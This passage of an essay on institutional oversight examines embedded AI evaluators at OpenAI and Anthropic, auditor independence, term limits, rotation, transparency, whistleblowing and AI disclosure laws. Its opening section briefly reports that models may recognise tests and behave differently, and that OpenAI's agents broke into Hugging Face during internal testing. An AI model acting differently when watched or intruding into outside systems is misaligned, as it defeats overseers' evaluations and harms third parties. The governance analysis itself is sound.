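Evaluators used to test a model mainly when it was finished and about to go on sale. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's four assessors, argues that this is too late. A model can do damage while only the company is using it. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model. And a model may recognise a test and behave differently. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face well before outsiders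 would have tested a finished product.

Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI in giving outside evaluators access. Six METR employees have desks and company computers at Anthropic, which encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic withholds model architecture because evaluators may also work for competitors, but says it will generally try to share it when there is a strong enough reason.

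Transluce says its access at OpenAI is not "employee-like". It can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether to agree. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, but they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee it has not approved in advance. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

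Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the terms do not meet Altman's promise. That seems right, judging by the published terms. The assessors may still find something important in a six-week look at selected material, but it is hard to describe that as employee-level access.

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk, because they cannot ask about a problem that nobody mentions. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputed this. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

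### Whether they have the expertise and time

METR, Apollo Research and Transluce specialise in this kind of work, so they are better qualified than most company directors to judge it, but they struggle with its scale. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated the Hugging Face break-in, spending six days on site in total. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was often wrong or overconfident. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.) To their credit, the investigators disclosed this weakness, but three people cannot check an AI company's work by hand.

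More money for evaluation would help, but its source matters. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and the two companies already had a joint business group. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Like Arthur Andersen, Accenture does have other business with the company it assesses, although nothing suggests that it has hidden anything.

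### Whether they are independent

Refusing payment solves only part of the problem. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, but it cannot do its work without access to OpenAI's models. A company may not invite back an evaluator that publishes a harsh report. In the inequality above, future access can replace future profit, and an evaluator who cares deeply about AI safety may value that access more than a fee. Losing access to even one company is serious because there are only a few leading AI companies.

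As recently as 5 October, both companies were also seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters for *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

Ten days later, Anthropic had given METR the right to publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices without a veto. Anthropic can still remove narrowly defined kinds of information, and METR can object publicly if it thinks a cut goes too far. Newer partners have fewer rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons part of Anthropic's August risk report, needs approval to publish.

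At OpenAI, Transluce controls its own report, but the company can ask it to remove confidential information. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which may be where some of the most important risks arise. Apollo Research can use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. Both organisations can explain publicly how such limits affected their conclusions, which helps readers tell whether an inspector found no problems or could not complete its inspection.

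One of the four agreements, with Goodfire, looks more like ordinary technical help. Goodfire studies the inner workings of AI models and will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work, though he welcomes it. He also mentions a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

The Gujarat audit experiment suggests a better arrangement. AI companies could pay into a common fund, and a public body could use it to pay evaluators and decide who inspects which company. Random assignment would be difficult with so few qualified organisations, and companies would worry about an evaluator passing their secrets to competitors. But even if there were only a short list of evaluators, having someone else choose from it would prevent a company from dropping a critic.

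### Whether anyone can stop anything

None of the embedded evaluators can halt a training run or a release, so they rely on publicity and on persuading someone who can. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that this kind of evaluation "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on companies' decisions.

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank cannot decline its examiners, who work for an authority that can impose penalties. Even so, supervisors with those powers did not prevent Silicon Valley Bank from failing.

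Transluce has limited access, but it will give its full, uncensored findings to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can stop a model's release. This gives the committee a source of information other than the company's managers. Transluce can also take disputes about access to the committee.

The White House Accord also sends audit results to directors. The one-page voluntary agreement has four layers of control, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Companies will monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee enforce repairs. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire the auditor by the end of the year and to "aim" to have the committee meet by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with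 signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

The Accord has no formal means of enforcement, as the law firm Baker Botts notes in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Companies hire their own auditors, much as plants did under Gujarat's old system, but unlike those plants, they are not legally required to have an audit. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells AI audits, so she has an interest in the answer, but Gujarat's independent checks show why the question is worth asking. The board committee could have real power over managers, but its independence may be hard to judge at a company such as OpenAI, where nearly all the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board.

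### Inspection by law

A law can at least require a company to have an auditor. Illinois's SB 315, a bill on outside audits of the developers of the most advanced AI models, takes this approach. But audits were already compulsory in Gujarat when most of the reports were unreliable, so any such law also needs to address who chooses the auditor, who pays and who checks the results.

AB 1405, a Californian bill introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, bar them from auditing companies in which they have a financial interest, and let the public report misconduct by auditors. Clients would still choose and pay their auditors, and neither the auditors nor the agency would gain the power to halt a model.

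The original version of SB 813, from the same year, would have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI developers. Certification would have been voluntary and would have given developers a defence against some lawsuits. A certifier could withdraw a certificate but could not take a model off the market. If developers could choose among several certifiers and paid their fees, the certifiers would have a reason to compete by being lenient. The attorney general could counter this by removing approval from a careless certifier, if his office had enough experts to recognise one. Neither bill became law in 2025, and neither had put an inspector inside an AI company by early December 2026.

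The European Commission has the strongest powers of any overseer in the table. It can demand documents from companies that provide general-purpose AI models in the EU. If the documents are not enough, or if it suspects a serious risk, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may include the source code. It can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

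The Commission does not depend on an AI company for its income or for an invitation to return. It is more likely to lack information and expertise. It has to recruit people who could earn far more at the companies they inspect, and it may not know which documents to request. The AI Act also mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, so the Commission may have little authority over a model that a company is still testing. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.

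## Term limits and rotation

Directors and inspectors can gradually lose their independence as they get to know the people they oversee. A term limit restricts how long someone may hold a post, while rotation moves people between posts within an organisation. Both work against entrenchment, the ability of office-holders to stay in place whatever their performance. But they also remove people who are doing their jobs well.

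### What a limit gains and loses

A term limit gives an office-holder less time to build up favours and makes the organisation practise replacing its leaders. A charity that changes its director every eight years has to train deputies and keep usable records, so no director becomes as indispensable as Michels's party leaders. OpenAI had little such practice when its board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, and it went through two interim chief executives in five days before he returned.

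One drawback of term limits is that people in their last permitted term can no longer earn another by doing well. Term limits also remove experienced people, which can shift power to permanent staff. A new legislator may have to ask a long-serving official how the budget works, and the official can choose what to explain. John Carey and colleagues (2006) surveyed legislators in all fifty American states after some states had introduced term limits. They found that the limits hardly changed what kind of people won seats but increased the influence of governors and the bureaucracy.

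### Mayors who cannot run again

Brazilian mayors may serve two consecutive terms. In 2003, the federal government began choosing towns by public lottery and auditing how they had spent federal money. *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (Ferraz and Finan, 2011) uses these audits to compare first-term mayors, who could run again, with second-term mayors, who could not. The first-term mayors misappropriated 27% less. Corruption involved an average of 7.4% of the audited money in towns with second-term mayors, and about 1.9 percentage points less in towns with first-term mayors.

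The economists' model explains why the prospect of another term might matter. Suppose voters will dismiss a mayor who steals an amount r today. If she behaves, she wins another term, which brings her salary and prestige worth E and a chance to steal an expected amount μ. A dishonest mayor will then behave only if

r ≤ δ(μ + E),

where δ is less than one because she values future gains less than present ones. If another term is worth £100,000 to her today, she will turn down a chance to steal £60,000. In her last term she has no election to lose, so she will take it. Oddly, part of what keeps her honest now is the prospect of stealing later.

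Second-term mayors might also steal more because they have had longer to learn how. Ferraz and Finan therefore compared them with first-term mayors who had held political office before, and the gap was at least as large as with first-term mayors overall. They also compared towns where the incumbent had narrowly won re-election with towns where he had narrowly lost. Those estimates were less precise but also showed more theft under second-term mayors.

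The gap was about nine percentage points in towns without local media. There was little gap in towns with local media or a public prosecutor, probably because last-term mayors there still feared exposure or punishment. First-term mayors were no better at avoiding mismanagement that voters rarely notice, such as storing medicines badly. The hope of re-election therefore seems to discipline mayors mainly in what voters can see, and other oversight can partly replace it.

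### What governors gain from a second term

Elections also let voters keep good leaders and remove bad ones. *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections* (Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose, 2011) separated this effect from the effect of leaders wanting another term, using data on American governors from 1950 to 2000. Fourteen states replaced a one-term limit with a two-term limit in that period.

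The researchers measured accountability by comparing first-term governors who could run again with those who could not. They measured competence by comparing governors in a second and final term with governors in a first and only term. Neither group could run again, but voters had already re-elected the second-term governors, who also had more experience.

| Outcome | Accountability: could run again | Competence: had won re-election |
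|---|---|---|
| State spending per person | About 5% lower | About 4% lower |
| State taxes per person | About 4% lower | About 3% lower |
| Interest rate on state debt | 0.06 percentage points lower | 0.07 percentage points lower |
| Annual economic growth | 0.66 percentage points higher | 0.45 percentage points higher, but not statistically significant |

A governor in a second and final term had less reason to work hard but was more likely to be good at the job, and the two effects were of similar size. This may explain why earlier researchers had found that the harm from term limits faded over time, as states moved from one-term to two-term limits. However, the study treats low spending and taxes as signs of good performance, and voters who wanted better schools might disagree.

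*How Do Electoral Incentives Affect Legislator Behavior?* warns that studies like these cannot fully separate incentives from selection, because politicians who win enough elections to reach a term limit may differ from those who do not. It followed the same state legislators before and after they became unable to run again, and found that they sponsored fewer bills and missed more votes in their last term.

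The political scientist Anthony Fowler concludes from the research that term limits would remove high-quality officials from office. In *Term Limits and Electoral Accountability*, Smart and Sturm argue for a two-term limit. It gives a politician less to gain from re-election, so she is more likely to act on her real preferences in her first term, and voters can better judge whether to give her a second. Their argument does not support a single-term limit, because voters could not re-elect her.

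### How relationships grow with time

Long service can also do harm. Coviello and Gagliarducci (2017), in *Tenure in Office and Public Procurement*, studied contracts for public works in Italian towns between 2000 and 2005. When a mayor served an extra term, 11.5% fewer firms bid for each contract, and repeat awards to the same firm rose by about 26%. The economists think mayors and favoured local firms gradually learned to collude. Experienced mayors' projects also had longer delays, which makes it less likely that they were paying for better work.

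Italy introduced a two-term limit for mayors in 1993 without counting terms already served. Mayors elected shortly before the reform could therefore serve one more term than those elected shortly after it. This let Coviello and Gagliarducci separate the effect of time already served from the effect of being unable to run again. The extra cost was small, about €3,400 on an average project of €540,000, but the pattern of repeat awards is more worrying.

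The Italian and Brazilian results are compatible, because a mayor may steal more when she has no election ahead of her and may also become closer to contractors the longer she stays in office.

### Rotating officials

Rotation is meant to break up these relationships. In 1998 the German government ordered regular rotation in posts exposed to corruption, and Abbink (1999), in *Staff Rotation*, tested the idea in a laboratory in Bonn. In each of thirty rounds, a participant playing a firm could offer money to another playing an official. The official then chose between two options, one of which gave the firm 20 units more but cost the official 6 and each of the sixteen other participants 3. Accepting a bribe carried a 0.3% risk that both players would lose all their earnings.

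In some sessions firms and officials stayed in the same pairs throughout, while in others the computer matched them at random in every round. Random matching cut the average bribe offered by 44%, from 2.93 units to 1.65. Officials made the harmful decision in 14.3% of rounds under random matching, compared with 43.3% when pairs stayed together. A firm that met a different official each time could not promise to reward a favour later, and an official could keep a bribe and do nothing in return.

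Later experiments mostly support the earlier findings about officials but not those about firms. *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020) found that rotation did not change the share of firms offering bribes, but officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer harmful decisions. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* (Bühren, 2020) found that officials in both countries were less likely to return a favour to a stranger.

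These experiments leave out many of the drawbacks of rotation. Abbink notes that his did not include extra training or officials' poorer knowledge of their cases. U4's *The efficacy of geographic staff rotation in preventing corruption* examines customs services, which move officials between offices at regular intervals. Each new arrival has to learn the local trade.

Rotation also requires someone to assign the posts. Robert Wade (1982) found that irrigation engineers in southern India paid their superiors and politicians for transfers to lucrative districts, then recovered the money from farmers and contractors. Rotation had moved the corruption to the people who controlled the transfers. Random assignment, as in the Gujarat audit experiment, would make such posts much harder to sell.

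### Long-serving directors and auditors

The evidence on company directors is mixed. Nikos Vafeas (2003) found that chief executives earned more when the committees setting their pay included directors with at least twenty years' service. But Ying Dou, Sidharth Sahgal and Emma Zhang (2015) found that companies with more independent directors who had served at least fifteen years paid their chief executives less and were more likely to dismiss them for poor results. Sterling Huang and Gilles Hilary (2018) found that a company's value tended to rise as its outside directors' average service increased to roughly ten years, and to fall as it increased further.

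None of these studies assigned directors' terms at random, and successful companies may keep their directors longer because they have less reason to replace them. British governance rules treat more than nine years' service as a possible threat to a director's independence. That is a reasonable prompt for a review, but length of service is a poor guide to whether any particular director is independent.

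Some laws limit how long an auditor may serve the same client. European Union law generally makes listed companies change audit firms after ten years, though countries can allow longer. American law lets the firm stay but requires the partner in charge to change every five years. Joseph Carcello and Albert Nagy (2004) found that fraudulent accounts were more common in an auditor's first three years with a client, and found no sign that long service made fraud more likely. The higher rate in the early years may be because new auditors miss things, but companies in trouble may also be more likely to change auditors.

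Italy offers better evidence because it long required listed companies to change auditors after nine years, normally three contracts of three years each. Mara Cameran, Annalisa Prencipe and Marco Trombetta (2016) found that auditors were stricter during the last contract, when they could not win another. However, Cameran and other colleagues (2015) found that new auditors needed about 17% more hours in their first year, and that the quality of accounts was lower in the first three years after a change than later.

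### Who decides on reappointment

People who hope to be reappointed try to please whoever decides on it. Voters decide whether a mayor stays, so she has a reason to serve them, at least in ways they can see. An auditor's renewal depends heavily on the client, so the auditor has a reason to be lenient. A term limit is therefore most likely to help when the people under inspection influence reappointment, or when an office-holder deals repeatedly with people who could offer favours. It is most likely to hurt when the people the organisation serves decide on reappointment and can judge the work.

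A single long term suits trustees and inspectors fairly well. Members of the European Central Bank's executive board serve eight years and judges of Germany's Constitutional Court twelve, and neither can be reappointed. If a job takes two years to learn, a four-year term leaves a novice in charge for half the time and a ten-year term for a fifth. But a bad appointment also lasts longer, so someone outside the organisation being overseen needs the power to remove a member for serious misconduct. Members may still be tempted to please a future employer, so a waiting period before they can join the organisation they oversaw would also help.

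Staggered terms, which end in different years, preserve experience. If five trustees serve five years each and one leaves every year, four experienced trustees always remain. Anyone trying to take over the board would need three appointments, which would take at least two years. But staggering makes a bad majority just as slow to replace. Lucian Bebchuk and Alma Cohen (2005) found that American companies with staggered boards tended to be worth less, while Martijn Cremers, Lubomir Litov and Simone Sepe (2017) followed companies over time and found no such harm.

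A strict term limit is harder to justify for chief executives, because a well-informed board can dismiss a bad one and keep a good one. But boards often avoid that decision. A contract that ends unless the board votes to renew it would force the board to decide, while still allowing a good chief executive to stay.

Whoever introduces a term limit can use it to remove critics. Magnum's nine-year rule, for example, disqualified three members of Ben & Jerry's independent board while that board was suing over its right to speak. Limits are safer if an organisation adopts them before anyone knows whom they will remove, or applies them only to new appointments.

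### Terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

The lawyers who designed Anthropic's trust wrote on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that its one-year terms are meant to make the trustees re-evaluate one another often. Neither their account nor Anthropic's own description of the trust mentions a limit on reappointment. Of the five trustees Anthropic named in 2023, only the chair, Neil Shah, remained by autumn 2026. Anthropic announced that Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson had "concluded their terms", which does not show whether they wanted to stay.

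One-year terms are probably too short. A trustee who wants another year has to please the other trustees, who must consult Anthropic's chief executive and directors about appointments. The company's leaders therefore have some influence, though no vote, over whether a trustee who annoys them can stay. Frequent departures also leave trustees little time to learn how to judge a technical dispute. Single terms of five or six years, ending in different years, would reduce both problems.

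Anthropic's founders, by contrast, have no fixed term. Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use the founders' special voting share, according to Financial Express. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* quotes the company's explanation that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". That may be true now, but nobody is required to check later whether it still is. Some other companies make their founders' extra votes expire after a set period unless shareholders renew them, but at Anthropic an expiry date could give those votes to investors who care less about the mission.

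Once most of the founders have gone and their special share no longer exists, the company's board will split into three groups of similar size with three-year terms, according to The Standard. On a board of seven, replacing a majority through ordinary elections would then take at least two annual votes. This would make a hostile takeover harder, but it would also make it harder for ordinary shareholders to replace a board that had abandoned the mission.

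OpenAI's memorandum with California's attorney general sets no fixed term for directors and no limit on reappointment. Because the Foundation's board and the company's overlap so much, most directors have a say in their own reappointment. OpenAI's biggest change of directors came from a crisis. Five of the six people on the board when it dismissed Altman were off it within two weeks. A regular timetable for replacing directors would have spread such changes out and kept more of the board's knowledge.

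### What can survive its founder

One view is that founders should gather only as much power as they can protect from corrupt successors and outside rivals. The Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius governed well by most accounts, but his son Commodus inherited the same power in 180 and used it badly. George Washington gave up the American presidency after two terms and left behind a system that did not depend on him. On this view, a founder who unites many small efforts may do more harm than good if bad leaders later take control of the combined organisation, because the separate efforts would not all have failed together.

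An organisation needs a plan for succession as well as good intentions. A billionaire who hires trustworthy people to run a foundation has not explained who will choose their replacements, or what will happen if those replacements have other aims. This is not an argument against every large organisation. Twenty companies that share a lake may fish it empty, while a single owner would have a reason to preserve it.

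Critics dispute the historical lesson. Rome's long peace benefited many people before it ended, and nobody knows whether several small states would have served them better. Scattered groups can also be easier to capture. Persia paid rival Greek cities to fight one another, and Spanish conquerors exploited divisions among the peoples of the Americas. A social movement with no membership rules or courts may follow whoever is most admired. More formal organisation could protect such a movement better than staying small.

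Another criticism is that a founder who can defend an organisation may still be wrong about what it should do. A leader who rarely hears criticism can keep power for decades and waste it. Few leaders think they have too much, so advice to gather less power may have little effect on those who most need it.

Washington's example supports a fixed limit on a leader's time in office, but it also depended on the elections, courts and Congress that were already working when he stepped down in 1797. The two-term custom lasted until 1940 without any law to enforce it. Even if Marcus Aurelius had retired early, Rome would still have had no lawful way to remove his son. A founder who wants to leave safely therefore has to give somebody else the power to dismiss the next leader, and preferably see them use it at least once.

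A founder can also avoid the problem by closing the organisation. Chuck Feeney had his foundation, the Atlantic Philanthropies, spend about $8 billion and then shut down in 2020. This works for a foundation that can finish giving its money away, but is much less practical for a central bank or a company whose products people use every day.

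## Transparency and whistleblowing

Voters, trustees and donors can remove a bad leader only if they find out what the leader has done. Transparency rules are meant to help them by requiring organisations to publish facts about themselves. When an organisation keeps a fact secret, outsiders often depend on a whistleblower, usually an insider who reports wrongdoing or danger against the organisation's wishes.

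### Why publishing a fact may change nothing

A fact changes how an organisation behaves only if someone records it, someone releases it, the people who receive it understand it, and one of them has the power to act on it.

Suppose a water company finds lead in a town's supply. If the technician never writes down the result, there is nothing to publish. If the company treats its test results as a trade secret, residents won't see them. If it publishes a figure of 18 micrograms per litre without mentioning that the legal limit is 10, few residents will worry. If residents understand the figure but have no other supplier and no regulator who will listen, they can only buy bottled water.

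Oversight failed at a different step in each of three earlier cases. The Phoenix veterans' hospital kept inaccurate waiting lists, Indonesian villagers could not tell that their road had too little gravel, and Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors knew about problems but did not make the bank fix them.

Improving one step does little good if another is broken. A company can even make things worse by publishing more, since readers may miss an alarming result in a 400-page safety report that they would notice in a short one.

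### Published audits and Brazilian voters

All four steps seem to have worked, at least partly, in Brazil's lottery audits of town governments. The lottery picked some towns before the municipal elections of October 2004 and others afterwards, so only some voters could learn the auditors' findings before voting. Ferraz and Finan (2008), in *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, compared the two groups among 373 towns whose mayors could run again, taking account of how many corruption violations the auditors reported.

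On average, an audit before the election made no significant difference to a mayor's chance of re-election. But the average combined gains for clean mayors with losses for corrupt ones. In the economists' preferred estimate, publication changed the chance of re-election by roughly

6.8 − 7.0v percentage points,

where v is the number of violations. A mayor with one violation was hardly affected, a mayor with two lost about seven points, and a mayor with three lost about fourteen. Voters apparently expected some corruption and punished only those mayors who were worse than they had assumed.

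Local radio made the effects larger. In towns with one station, two reported violations lowered a mayor's chance of re-election by 11 percentage points, while a clean report in a town with local radio raised it by 17 points. Few Brazilians outside the big cities read newspapers, so radio was probably how most people heard about the audits. Rival candidates also publicised the audits. In Viçosa, the mayor's opponent handed out pamphlets about the audit and showed it on a large screen in the town centre, and the mayor lost by 200 votes.

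The size of these effects is uncertain. The preferred estimate leaves out 11 towns with more than five violations and is statistically significant only at the 10% level. With those towns included, the estimate is about half as large and not significant. The lottery also did not determine which towns had radio stations, although the results held up when Ferraz and Finan controlled for differences in education, population and political competition.

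### School grants in Uganda

A more famous example comes from Uganda, where the central government paid districts a grant for each primary-school pupil. A survey of 250 schools found that in 1995 only about 22% of the money due to schools reached them. Many parents and teachers did not know the grant existed. The government then began publishing the monthly payments in newspapers, so that schools could see what their district had received.

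Reinikka and Svensson (2004), in *The Power of Information*, reported that the share diverted fell from 80% in 1995 to less than 20% in 2001. People in international development often retold this as proof that a newspaper notice could nearly end corruption. Hubbard (2007), in *Putting the Power of Transparency in Context*, showed that the story was more complicated.

In the same years, the government also began paying the school grant separately into district accounts instead of bundling it with more than twenty others. It abolished compulsory school fees in 1997, which brought in about 2.6 million more pupils and made the grant a national political issue. The World Bank and the American aid agency made some of their support conditional on better accounting.

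The best evidence that the newspapers themselves helped is that schools with access to one improved by about 14 percentage points more than schools without. That difference is less than a quarter of the average improvement, which was about 60 points. The campaign may have had a larger effect, because district officials could not always tell which schools were informed and might have treated them all better. Reinikka and Svensson once suggested that the campaign explained nearly 75% of the improvement, but they did not repeat the figure in later versions, and Svensson told Hubbard that they had become less comfortable with the assumptions behind it.

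Hubbard also calculated that the amount diverted fell by only 12% after inflation, because the grant had grown so much. That figure is correct but understates the reforms' success. By his numbers, the money reaching schools rose from under 2 billion shillings to about 32 billion, a large increase even after inflation.

A later replication, *Information Reduces Corruption and Improves Enrolment (But Not Schooling)*, confirmed that the newspaper campaign reduced diversion. It also found evidence that enrolment rose, but only with an improved measure of enrolment, and it could not confirm that pupils learned more. The campaign therefore seems to have worked, but as one part of a larger reform.

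Disclosure also worked less well where parents had little power. A study of a related grant for school buildings found that it helped only in communities literate and assertive enough to complain. Officials could buy off people in very poor places. Abolishing fees may have weakened oversight further, since parents who no longer paid for a school had less reason to check its accounts.

### When watching decisions makes them worse

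Openness has drawbacks even when nobody is stealing. The usual objections are that publication helps competitors or enemies, or wastes staff time. Another problem, which Prat (2005) identified in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, is that an agent who knows people are watching may ignore her own evidence and do what a clever person would be expected to do.

His model distinguishes between seeing what an agent does and seeing the result. Suppose, using his numbers, that a fund manager must choose each year between shares and bonds, each of which does better in half of all years. Half of managers are able and half are poor, and no manager knows which kind she is. When shares are about to do better, an able manager's research always shows it, but when bonds are about to do better, her research is no better than a coin toss. A poor manager's research is always a coin toss.

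If the investor sees only whether the choice was right, the manager's best plan is to follow her research, and she will be right 62.5% of the time. The investor may also see which asset she bought. If managers still followed their research in that case, the investor would make the following estimates of the chance that a manager is able.

| Manager's choice | If shares did better | If bonds did better |
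|---|---|---|
| Shares | 67% | 50% |
| Bonds | 0% | 50% |

Buying shares never makes a manager look worse than buying bonds, and sometimes makes her look better. So a manager will buy shares even when her research favours bonds. Once all managers do this, they are right only half the time, and the investor can no longer tell which of them are skilled.

Prat proved that this problem arises only when one choice is much better evidence of ability than the other, so it does not justify secrecy in general. In other cases, seeing the decision does no harm and helps the principal to judge the agent. Seeing results also reduces the temptation to conform, because an agent who ignores good evidence will fail more often. Prat concluded that organisations should generally not reveal a decision before people can observe its results. Many freedom-of-information laws similarly protect internal advice while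 officials are still deciding.

When a decision could cause irreversible harm, outsiders need to know about the risk before the organisation acts, rather than waiting to see the outcome. For example, an AI company deciding whether to release a model that might help someone make a weapon could publish its test results and the reasons for its final decision, while keeping private which employee argued for which option.

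### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The American central bank provided an unusual test of these ideas. Its Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets interest rates, had recorded its meetings since the 1970s to help staff write the minutes. Members believed that staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, after pressure from politicians, the chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that the bank had kept transcripts all along. It soon agreed to publish past and future transcripts after a five-year delay.

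Greenspan had warned Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) tested this in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, using software that sorts speech into topics to compare what members said before and after they knew the public would read their words. Since interest rates and the economy were also changing, they looked at whether newer members changed more than experienced ones. Newer members have more of a reputation to build, so publication should affect them more.

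Meetings became less interactive and more scripted, much as Greenspan had feared. When members discussed the state of the economy, which they could prepare for, the newer ones covered more topics and used more numbers. This suggests they were preparing more, which economists call the discipline effect. When the committee discussed what to do about interest rates, the same members interrupted less, covered fewer topics and used less dissenting language, which suggests conformity.

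To compare the two effects, Hansen and colleagues measured how far each member's choice of topics influenced what colleagues talked about later. Newer members became more influential, especially on Greenspan. The researchers took this to mean that the benefit of better preparation was at least as large as the harm from conformity. That is a reasonable reading, but the study measured conversation, so it does not show whether the committee set better interest rates.

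The voting record gives some support to the pessimists. Members of the bank's central board of governors cast 208 dissenting votes between 1957 and 2013, but only four of them after 1993. Members may have begun settling their disagreements in unrecorded conversations before the meeting. If so, publishing the transcripts made part of the real discussion less visible.

### Who exposes fraud

Organisations rarely publish evidence of their own fraud, even when the rules require it. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examines 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, drawing on about 800 news articles for each. Employees and outsiders exposed 152 of them, and the companies' own boards or managers exposed the rest.

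Employees exposed 17% of these frauds, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, exposed about 15%, journalists and industry regulators 13% each, auditors about 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7%. Journalists' share rose to 24% when the researchers gave more weight to frauds with larger fines and settlements. Some of the journalists' stories may have begun with an employee's secret tip, so the figure for employees is probably too low.

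Employees did well because, like industry regulators, they came across evidence in the course of their normal work, while short sellers and the Securities and Exchange Commission had to search for it. But 82% of the employees who gave their names said that the company had dismissed them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties, and several said they would not speak up again. The percentage is imprecise because it represents about 14 people out of 17. It also covers only people who had decided that speaking was worth the risk, and others presumably expected worse and kept quiet.

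Auditors also had reason to stay silent. Half of those who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with around 15% of those whose client's fraud came out another way. Exposing fraud did not reliably win them new clients either.

Money seemed to encourage employees to report fraud. Under the American False Claims Act, someone who reveals a fraud against the government can receive between 15% and 30% of the money the government recovers. Such rewards are most available in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of healthcare frauds but only 14% of those in other industries. The researchers checked whether rewards encouraged baseless accusations and found that weak lawsuits were less common in healthcare. They found no sign that the protection against retaliation Congress gave employees in 2002 led more of them to come forward, though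 their data ended only two years later.

A reward works only if the expected payment exceeds the expected loss. Suppose an employee expects to lose $500,000 in future earnings by speaking up, has a 10% chance of winning her case, and would receive 20% of whatever the government recovers. Her expected reward exceeds her loss only if the government would recover more than $25 million by winning. A large fraud can lead to a recovery of that size, but the government may recover nothing over a dangerous practice that has not yet hurt anyone.

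### OpenAI's exit agreements

A company can also pay people to keep quiet. In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements that barred them for life from criticising the company. The agreements also forbade them to mention the restriction. People who refused could lose shares they had already earned, which for many were worth far more than their salaries. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, said his shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

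The secrecy clause did further damage because it kept outsiders from knowing how little the silence of former employees meant. Suppose three in ten people who leave a company have serious concerns and would voice them if they were free to. The chance that ten people in a row leave without complaining is only about 3%, so their silence would be good evidence that the company was well run. If all ten have signed agreements not to criticise the company, their silence is not evidence of this.

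Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's shares, though Vox later published company documents he had signed that allowed OpenAI to take the shares back. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares. Within a week of the first story, it told former employees that they could keep their shares and released most of them from the promise not to criticise it. In July 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained similar promises and said it would not enforce them.

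Employees were still bound by ordinary confidentiality rules after the agreements ended, and companies have good reasons to protect security details and customers' data. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies for an anonymous way to raise concerns with directors, regulators and independent experts. They pointed out that whistleblower laws mostly cover illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them came from legal activities.

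### Disclosure laws for AI companies

Two American states have since passed laws that partly address this complaint. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended to resemble it, takes effect in January 2027. Both laws place their strictest duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train the most powerful models.

| Subject | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
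|---|---|---|
| What large developers publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | A similar safety framework |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident to the state | 15 days after discovering it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after determining that it happened |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
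| Whistleblowers | Special protection for staff who handle the most serious risks | No special protection, though general state labour law applies |

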